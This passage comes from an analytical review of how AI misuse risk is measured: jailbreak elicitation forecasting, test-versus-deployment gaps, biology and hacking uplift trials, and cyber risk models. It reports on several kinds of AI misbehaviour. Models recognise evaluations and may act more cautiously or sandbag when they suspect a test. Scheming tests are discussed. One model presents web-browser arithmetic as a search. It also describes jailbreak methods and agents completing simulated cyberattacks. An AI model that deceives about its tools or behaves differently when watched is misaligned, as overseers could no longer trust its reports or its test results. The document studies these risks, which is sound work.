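(The last line in the paper has "log n − b", which seems to be a slip because it doesn't follow from the line before.) The forecast worst-query risk is the probability that corresponds to the score Q(n), which is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

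Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest query has one of 10⁻³. As the number of queries rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the exponent (ignoring its minus sign) shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The straight line means that it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every further tenfold increase, to 2.25 for 10,000 queries and about 1.69 for 100,000. The riskiest query in the test works about once in 1,000 tries, but the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is about once in 49.

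To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They used small batches to forecast the worst-query risk in much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk in 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were between a tenth of the true value and ten times it. Across all the batch sizes they tried, 72% fell in that range.

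They compared the Gumbel method with a simpler one, the log-normal, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so its forecast of the extremes depends mostly on ordinary queries. The log-normal forecasts were off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, against 1.7 for the Gumbel method. They also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34%, and an underestimate is the dangerous mistake for a company deciding on a release. The gap was wider for the frequency of highly effective queries, where the Gumbel forecasts were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average and the log-normal ones by between 3.3 and 4.

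An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still large. If 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average. The forecasts are usually decent but sometimes very wrong, and a developer with only one forecast can't easily tell which kind it is. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates.

There are several reasons not to read these forecasts as predictions of misuse:

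- The test queries and the "deployment" queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries and kept the kind of query fixed.
- The simulated attackers didn't adapt. A person who learns from each refusal will probably reach the effective prompts sooner than random sampling would, and one who copies a published jailbreak starts with them.
- The models were versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, which are now several generations old.
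- Most of the experiments forecast the probability of one specific sentence. In a smaller one, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the best query would succeed in more than half of its tries. But an answer can contain the right word and still be useless, and nobody in the study tried to use one.

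The result is encouraging, though, for the narrower task of forecasting outputs, because developers could report more than whether a prompt worked. The main obstacle is that measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by brute force takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues reduce that number by altering a model's internal activity so that it complies more often, sampling from this unsafe version, and then correcting for the alteration. If the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a success. This method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's internals, so for closed models only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can use it.

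### When real requests differ from test requests

Every probability in these studies is specific to a model and a pool of requests. Red teamers deliberately search outside the pool of ordinary requests for prompts that make the model fail. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that this finds severe failures but does not show how likely they are.

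Their own method tracks how rare the behaviour is. It starts with random prompts from a defined pool, keeps those with the worst results (say the worst tenth), searches among similar prompts, and repeats. Three rounds that each keep the worst tenth lead to behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. They tested the method on rambling and repetition, which waste computing power but are not misuse. Their estimates varied substantially with the pool of prompts, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use.

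Kaur points out that no number of harmless answers to one pool of requests can set an upper limit on the rate of harm in another, unless testers can justify an assumption that links the two pools. All the dangerous answers might come from requests that are rare in the test and common outside it.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries (0.18 and 0.19, against 0.057 and 0.055). This isn't very surprising, since the collection mainly shows ordinary use, and most people don't ask a chatbot for help with a crime. The benchmarks could still be close to what attackers write. Kaur makes the same caveat and knows of no large public collection of real attacks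 that would settle the matter.

Angell and colleagues found that small changes to the wording of a harmful request, made without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They conclude that an estimate for a single request is a poor guide to risk in deployment. Estimates for a set of requests better predicted the average and worst-case risk on new ones.

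A direct check is to compare test scores with what a model later does for its users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) makes this comparison for four models in the GPT-5 series. One of OpenAI's standard pre-release tests uses "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. After release, an automated grader checked a sample of ChatGPT conversations for the same kinds of misbehaviour. Two of the categories come close to misuse: helping with violent crime or related offences, and helping with illegal conduct that involves no direct violence.

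| Model | Violent wrongdoing: unsafe answers in the test | Violent wrongdoing: cases per 100,000 replies in real use | Non-violent wrongdoing: unsafe answers in the test | Non-violent wrongdoing: cases per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.8% | 35.2 | 11.4% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.1% | 19.7 | 16.3% | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 24.9 | 7.7% | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 15.9 | 0.0% | 11.4 |

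For violent wrongdoing, the test ranked the models almost backwards. GPT-5 had the best score and the highest rate in real use, and at each of the three later releases the score and the rate moved in opposite directions. For non-violent wrongdoing, the test ranked the models nearly correctly but was a poor guide to the actual rates. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers in the test, yet its rate in real use was only slightly lower than GPT-5.2's. Williams and colleagues used the relationship between scores and rates for earlier models to forecast a rate from the test score, and got 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4, 16 times as high.

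The comparison covers only four models, and some of the rates rest on small counts, such as the roughly 40 cases behind the GPT-5.1 figure for violent wrongdoing. But the match between test scores and real rates is not much better across all nine categories with a score. In the 13 instances where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the score moved in the right direction seven times. Three of the six failures were in the extremism category, where the test found no unsafe answers from any of the four models, although the rate in real use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. Kaur's calculation is a reason for caution about clean results like these.

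A plausible reason for the poor fit is that the rate of harmful help depends on both how many people ask for it and how readily the model complies, while a test with fixed prompts measures only compliance. If fewer people ask GPT-5.1 about violent crime than asked GPT-5, its rate of harmful help can fall even if the model has become more willing to give it. A test set made of past failures may also be unusual, since developers have good reason to train new models against those failures.

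As an alternative, Williams and colleagues propose deployment simulation, which removes the selection of prompts. They take a random sample of recent conversations, replace the old model's last reply with one from the new model, and count the misbehaviour. This predicted the right direction for 12 of the same 13 large changes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content and lying about tools.

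The simulation did less well against a simple baseline. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that it would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming no change from the previous model. It was closer for 11 of the 20 categories but not significantly better overall (p = 0.66). Among the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it was closer for 8. Its largest error was 21-fold, for what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search.

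Most of the large errors came from flaws in the simulation, such as differences between the test software and the live product. Changes in what people asked mattered less. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. Replaying public ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private data. So for common misbehaviour in ordinary chats, using somewhat outdated requests seems to reduce accuracy less than using requests chosen for their difficulty.

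The study provides much less evidence about serious misuse. It left out business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, temporary chats, and everyone who doesn't let OpenAI use their data. Someone planning a crime would presumably prefer to use the models in one of these ways. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and presents it as a complement to red teaming. The rates also count replies that a grader flagged, without showing whether anyone acted on them. Because the test scores were shares of unsafe answers, the comparison doesn't show whether hours or dollars of attacker effort would have predicted real use any better.

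### When a model recognises the test

Models can also detect differences between test requests and real ones. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of standard AI tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

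A model that can spot a test when asked may not act on that knowledge. The model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of cases in tests for scheming, where a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. It never did so in the capability tests, and did so in only 0.018% of real conversations.

If a model behaves more cautiously when it suspects a test, its safeguard threshold will look higher than it is for real users. If it holds back its abilities, its capability threshold will look too low. Kaur notes that a red team might bring out the dangerous capability in 90% of its runs on a reference model but do much worse against a new model that recognises the procedure. The team would then treat its failure as stronger evidence than it is that the new model lacks the capability.

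It isn't clear how much of this applies to misuse. None of the tests Williams and colleagues examined consisted of requests for harmful help. An attacker's messages may look about as artificial as a red teamer's, in which case the model would treat both with equal caution.

### From easier tasks to harder ones

Testers often can't measure the ability they worry about most, or want a warning before a model has it, so they test something easier and infer the rest. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan suggests checking whether people can make such inferences. Evaluators would see the results of one set of tests, predict the results of a second set, and be graded on accuracy. If they can't predict how the model does on more tests, they probably can't predict what it will do in the world either. Chan admits that running the additional tests might be just as useful.

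Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, did something similar in retrospect. In May 2024 it built precursor tests for two skills that scheming seems to require, reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what others know. In December 2024 it published tests of scheming itself. Its *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the scores of 22 models on both sets of tests. Each task had easy, medium and hard versions, which differed in how many hints the model received, and every model attempted each version 100 times.

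Apollo Research tested whether the precursor tests could have reliably warned of scheming ability. This would require a cut-off on each test such that no model below the precursor cut-off scored above the scheming cut-off. Apollo tried 100 combinations of cut-offs at each level of difficulty. Some missed few models, but many of those held almost trivially, and overall Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk uses. A straight-line fit also predicted scheming scores poorly from precursor scores, even with the benefit of hindsight.

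Apollo Research rates its tasks' power to predict results on scheming tests as low to medium, depending on the analysis. The easy versions were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. Apollo attributes this to its design of the hard tasks, many of which required one unexpected insight. In one, a filter silently changed the model's words, and the model had to notice without a hint. Even very capable models rarely checked, and scored zero. A warning based on that task would not have triggered, even though the same models did well on the scheming tests.

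Apollo Research calls the work less rigorous than a published paper and advises against broad conclusions. Its scheming tests also partly measure whether a model is inclined to scheme, and there is no particular reason to expect skill at an easier task to predict that inclination. This should be less of a problem for misuse, because the human attacker supplies the bad intention and the model only has to be able and willing to help. So performance on easier hacking tasks may well predict performance on harder ones better than self-reasoning predicts scheming.

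A model that fails a long task at one step gets the same score whether it could have completed all of the later steps or none of them. A better tool, or a person who helps with that step, can then turn a zero into a success without any change in the model. This weakens the premise that testers will see precursor abilities before the dangerous ones.

Apollo Research recommends testing the dangerous ability directly wherever possible. For hacking, testers can often do this in a simulated network. For biological weapons, they can't let anyone carry out the whole task, so they have to test harmless pieces of it and judge the overall ability from the results.

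## From a dangerous answer to useful help

Most safeguard and capability tests examine only the model's output. Other studies are needed to show whether that output is correct and how much uplift it gives a person.

### Whether a jailbroken answer is correct

Answers to dangerous questions are hard to grade. Only an expert can judge a bomb design, and even an expert can't tell whether the model would have produced a better one without the jailbreak. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using questions with known answers, mostly school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about biosecurity. They measured how many a model got right, made the model refuse such questions, then jailbroke it and measured again.

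For most models, the researchers created the refusals with an instruction or extra training. To test the refusals that Anthropic had built into Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs. Strange wording might cause mistakes by itself, so they kept only the problems the model could solve when the dangerous subject was replaced with a harmless one, such as unicorns.

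The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions that the model answers, so refusals don't add to the tax.

Across eight kinds of attack, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems, but one attack cut its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. The most damaging attacks substantially rewrote the request. The mistakes weren't always obvious. In one example, a jailbroken model worked through a long problem about a smuggler's pay, but misplaced some of the raises and answered 7 instead of 20. A judge that checks only for compliance would count this answer as a successful jailbreak.

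Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack gets an answer and how much it lowers the accuracy of the answers. Suppose attack A gets answers to 95 of 100 questions, but only 8% of them are right, while attack B gets 20 answers, of which 90% are right. Attack A has almost five times the success rate but yields only about 8 correct answers, compared with 18 for attack B.

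The loss of accuracy was about as large for larger Llama models as for smaller ones, and it didn't increase with the difficulty of the maths. It was smaller when attacks got past Claude 3.5 Haiku's own refusals. Some attacks got an answer from that model more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy was 26%.

These models are old, and the biggest losses of accuracy involved refusals that the researchers had added themselves. Some of the eight attacks barely reduced accuracy, and an attacker can choose one of those, so a developer can't count on the loss of accuracy as a safeguard. It may still stop some novices, who have no answer key and could follow a wrong answer without noticing.

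Jailbreaks built by experts seem to reduce the accuracy of a model's answers very little. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its universal jailbreaks reliably drew out answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Its experts build attacks for the specific system they are testing, whereas Nikolić and colleagues applied existing techniques. This may explain much of the difference between their results.

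This finding addresses only part of AISI's warning that compliance may not indicate risk, because the unprotected model's answers may be wrong or too technical for a novice. In biology, wrong answers are becoming the smaller of these two problems. On AISI's questions about troubleshooting biology experiments, human experts scored 44% and the best models scored a little over 80%. Researchers have to test novices to find out whether they can use such answers.

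### What novices gain on paper

An uplift trial gives some participants access to AI models and others only the internet, then compares how well they do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports one with eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered many questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with access could use several leading models from the first half of 2025 and compare the models' answers.

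With models, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this doesn't mean 4.16 times as many correct answers. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times. (The paper's abstract calls this "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the slip.)

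The gain varied a lot between tasks. Here are four of them, with the average score out of 1:

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 |
| Questions on human pathogens | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 |
| A biology programming task | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 |
| Long-form virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 |

On the troubleshooting and pathogen questions, novices with models outscored experts without them, who averaged 0.222 and 0.310. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and a score of 0.277 still means most answers were wrong.

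The long-form virology task is the exception. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the scientific paper that the task was based on, so nobody needed a model to find it. Part of the participants' instructions was also missing by accident, and some models refused to help, so the result is weak evidence that models can't help with this kind of work. But it does illustrate that models provide less uplift to people who already have other help, such as the right paper or a knowledgeable colleague.

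Models also made the novices more confident, and that confidence was partly justified. When participants with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for participants without models. An attacker with the same accuracy would still be wrong more than half the time when completely certain, which could waste months of work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a determined person who is refused knows to look elsewhere.

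AISI ran a similar comparison on written laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure as a group with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI counted a protocol as infeasible if it lacked any essential component, and checked its scoring by trying out selected protocols in a laboratory. An odds ratio alone doesn't show how many people succeed. If 5% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, about 20% of the group with models would have done so, but if 50% did, the figure with models would be about 82%.

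The two studies agree well, considering how much their tasks differ. But both measured written work, and writing a protocol doesn't show that someone can carry it out.

### What novices gain in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One of the trial's organisers recalls in a post published by METR (2026) that nobody knew whether a novice could use that ability to do laboratory work. Earlier laboratory studies had involved at most ten people or covered only short tasks.

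*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of practical experience with the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet.

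Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured roughly what a person gains after getting past those classifiers.

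The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio, the success rate with models divided by the rate without, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6.

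Other measures looked better for the models. In the cell culture task, where participants had to keep cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059, just short of the usual standard of significance). Those with models also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

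After seeing how few people finished, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the core tasks, the ratio was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it deserves less trust than the main result, but it uses much more of the data.

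These models probably helped a little, and participants seem to have agreed. During the study, people without models grew more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models grew less convinced that they had helped.

### Why the two kinds of trial disagree

The disagreement between the written and laboratory results could be partly chance, because so few people completed the core tasks. Success was much rarer than almost anyone had expected:

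| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, an effect that many people would find worrying.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.16, as they did for correct answers in the written trial, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%. That is 3.4 times as high, which is outside the laboratory trial's interval. An effect at the bottom of the written trial's range would just about fit inside it.

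Laboratory work also relies on tacit skill, which people learn by watching and practising rather than reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which supports this explanation. The results for individual tasks support it less well. Cell culture requires tacit skill, yet more than half of the people without models managed it, and it was the task where models seemed to help most.

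One task was partly desk work in which participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents, and the models often suggested the wrong ones. Participants with access to models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were about as likely as the others to request the correct ones. Some of the shortfall therefore came from mistakes in the models' answers rather than from poor lab technique.

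Participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to show a model what has gone wrong in a dish. However, heavier users weren't clearly more successful at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). In AISI's internal laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed, but it is hard to tell whether the interaction caused the success, because people who are making progress have more reason to keep asking questions.

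The written trial gives better evidence that novices used the models poorly, because models working alone often beat novices who had their help. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 0.492 and novices with models scored 0.253, about half as much. People did better than the models on one very hard general exam, but a few of them had found its questions online.

The most important difference may be how benchmark questions are worded. Experts write them in technical language and include the relevant details. Participants in the written trial had these questions and could pass them to a model. Participants in the laboratory had to write their own. Someone whose cells were dying had to notice the problem, decide which details mattered, describe them, and judge whether the reply made sense. Hong and colleagues also point out that novices may not recognise a wrong answer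 or know what to ask next.

Finally, the models in the laboratory trial are now out of date. Participants started with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites newer work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure. Accurate guidance doesn't establish uplift without a comparison group, but it suggests that models' mistakes will explain less of the gap in future. Users' need to notice a problem and describe it to the model will probably remain a limit for longer.

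The laboratory trial could also overstate what novices can do. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, separated the tasks, and simplified some of them. Completing all three core tasks in those conditions is much easier than running a secret project alone.

### Hacking, where the model can do the work itself

The largest randomised trial on hacking gives only weak support for the idea that a model's abilities carry over to users more directly when no laboratory work is needed. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three series of challenges, each simulating an attack from start to finish. Half could use leading chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude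 Opus 4.1.

Almost nobody completed the two harder series, with or without AI. Access to AI raised the completion rate on the easiest series by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for participants with technical backgrounds. Most of the trial's estimates of uplift, including these, are so uncertain that there may have been no effect. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but those differences weren't statistically significant either.

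AI helped novices most on the first questions of each series, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. It taught them some basics or encouraged them to continue, but helped less with the harder steps that followed. If the same is true of real attackers, chatbots of this generation would have increased the number of people who get started more than the damage any one of them could do, and so affected the likelihood of misuse more than its severity.

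Newer tools did much better within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. In the earlier trial, people with chatbots had up to eight hours and still failed the harder ones. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and intervened only slightly, when a process got stuck.

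They conclude that such attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install the program. That is plausible, but the follow-up wasn't an uplift trial, because researchers operated the agent and no novices took part. At least once, a model also saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target. The targets were unpatched and undefended, so the result mainly concerns neglected systems, which are unfortunately common.

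Some evidence also comes from a 72-hour hacking competition. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of the 120 active teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, which fits the larger gain for novices in the RAND trial. But teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may already have been more skilled or committed.

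The RAND trial and its follow-up suggest why a capability threshold could predict useful help better in hacking than in biology. A chatbot's user has to understand each answer and act on it, so the user can often do much less than the model's ability would suggest. In hacking, an agent can act for the user, while in biology a person still has to do most of the laboratory work. Once an agent can complete a whole cyberattack, its score is close to a direct measure of what a user with very little skill could do against a similar target.

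### What benchmark scores predicted in these trials

High benchmark scores correctly predicted that models would help novices answer similar questions, but they were a poor guide to how well the novices would do. People using models sometimes scored half as much as the models alone. One model beat 94% of experts on a benchmark, but in the laboratory, models did not measurably help novices complete the core tasks, and helped at best modestly on individual tasks. Inferring from the benchmark that novices could do expert work with mid-2025 models would have been badly wrong.

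Models with higher scores could still give more uplift, but none of the trials tested this weaker claim. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a stronger or a weaker model and give them the same tasks. The biology trials instead let participants switch freely between leading models. The RAND challenges come closest to such a test, because newer and more capable models succeeded where people with older ones had failed. But the newer models worked as agents and the older ones as chatbots, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from greater ability and how much from removing the human.

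The trials provide even less evidence about safeguard thresholds. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse in realistic situations. That conclusion is too strong, since a participant who never mentioned a refusal may never have asked for anything a safeguard should block. The tasks were benchmark questions, not open requests for a weapon, and some participants had experience testing models.

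Refusals were more noticeable in the RAND trial. Half of the participants with AI access were refused at least once, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up messages to continue. The extra messages slowed them down, but three messages are a small obstacle compared with hours of expert work. To measure how much uplift safeguards prevent, a trial would need a third group using the same model with its safeguards off.

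### Measuring uplift directly

If benchmark scores are such an uncertain guide, developers could measure uplift itself. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper by Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT, sets out how. It recommends at least three conditions: people without AI, AI without people, and people with AI. Its main measure is the uplift ratio,

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people alone

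A ratio of 1 means that the model adds nothing. The AI-alone condition shows whether people contribute anything. In the written biology trial, they often made the result worse than what the AI produced alone.

If nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the model has given people a new ability, but in a small trial it could easily be luck. If 2% of people can do a task unaided, a group of 30 has a 55% chance of including no one who can, and a single success in the group with AI would then make U infinite.

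Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm, which reverses a common priority in behavioural science. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety, and give fivefold as an example. By that standard, the laboratory trial was more informative than its low completion rates suggest, because its interval excludes a fivefold effect. If a doubling is already unacceptable, the result is mostly inconclusive. They also reject the common practice of treating "no significant difference" as "no difference". A developer who claims that a model is safe should have to show that the effect lies within limits set in advance.

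Like biological capability tests, uplift trials have to use harmless proxies for the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether performance on one proxy predicts performance on similar proxies, and requiring the score to explain at least a quarter of the variation in new data. This is a sensible minimum, but it only validates harmless tasks against other harmless tasks.

Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published theirs about six months after it ended, and the RAND team's follow-up appeared less than a month after the trial it superseded. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose using past trials to estimate how changes in benchmark scores translate into changes in uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. They would run human trials only as spot checks and on models whose predicted uplift is too high. Researchers could then test the assumption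 behind capability thresholds. There are currently too few trials to estimate this relationship, and they used different tasks and largely the same generation of AI.

Companies already act on uplift results. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter protections. But uplift doesn't translate directly into harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

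## Risk models that turn a threshold into expected harm

A risk model puts a number on each link between a test result and the damage, then multiplies the numbers. For cyberattacks, the usual form is

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

An attack has several steps, and all of them have to work, so the chance of success is itself a product of probabilities. Each one is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did.

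Suppose that 10 criminal groups each attack large companies five times a year. They get into the company's network 30% of the time. Once inside, they get their malware working 25% of the time, and with working malware they reach the money or data 40% of the time. Each success costs the victim $10 million. The expected harm is

10 × 5 × 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.4 × $10 million = $15 million a year

or one and a half successful attacks. If AI help raises the malware step from 0.25 to 0.5, there are three successful attacks a year and the expected harm doubles to $30 million. Each success still costs $10 million, so the AI has raised the likelihood of misuse and left its severity alone. Severity would rise only if the AI let the groups attack companies with more to lose, or use more damaging methods.

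The formula also limits how much a single step can matter. Perfect malware could only quadruple the total, because the groups already succeed at that step a quarter of the time. Small gains at every step can do nearly as much. A ten-step attack succeeds 11% of the time if each step works 80% of the time, and 35% of the time if each step works 90% of the time. A capability test of one skill can therefore badly underestimate the risk from an AI that helps a little with every step.

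### What a benchmark score is worth to a criminal

To use the formula, someone has to estimate how much a given test score changes each number in it. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for one step of one attack. Most of them work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risk.

In the study's scenario, a criminal group sends targeted deceptive messages to staff at an S&P 500 company, gets into its systems and installs malware. The group then takes control of more of the network and steals data or money, or demands a ransom. The scenario has six parts: the number of groups, the number of attempts, getting in, developing and deploying the malware, achieving the group's aims, and the damage. The study estimated only the malware part, because it depends on coding skill, which several benchmarks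 measure. Professional forecasters in a separate study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which gives a rough ranking by difficulty. For the five tasks, these times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts imagined an AI that could solve it but nothing harder, and estimated how likely the group would be to succeed with that AI's help. They had 15 minutes per task to write down an estimate, talk it over in one of two discussion groups, and revise it. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings rather than force agreement. One expert lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%.

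Murray and colleagues report that the AI models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. An AI that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

Very few people produced these figures. Of 20 invited experts, nine attended, two left after the first hour, and the researchers excluded two more who had misread the question. For the three hardest tasks, that leaves five people. The averages below come from the published individual answers:

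| Fastest human time for the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

For the hardest task, the three people in group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in group B both answered 38%. The average was 58%, which is more than 10 points from anyone's answer. In the example with 10 criminal groups, group A's answers give an expected harm of $43 million a year and group B's give $23 million.

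Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B replied that the puzzles are isolated, while real malware has to handle many connected problems at once, and that few people know how to use an AI effectively for this. RAND's 2026 follow-up trial has since weakened group B's point about skill, because an AI agent completed whole simulated attacks with almost no expert guidance. The trial's targets were undefended, though, so group B could still be right about attacks on a well-run company.

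The estimates may also be biased upward. The experts saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some said afterwards that they felt pulled to raise their estimate with each task.

The range that applies depends on how well current models do on the benchmark. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a larger project also led by SaferAI, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of 37 Cybench tasks. The model solved about 99% of the tasks that took the fastest team less than 21 minutes, half of those that took 21 to 90 minutes, and 14% of the longer ones. The range of 30% to 35% therefore still looked about right in October 2025.

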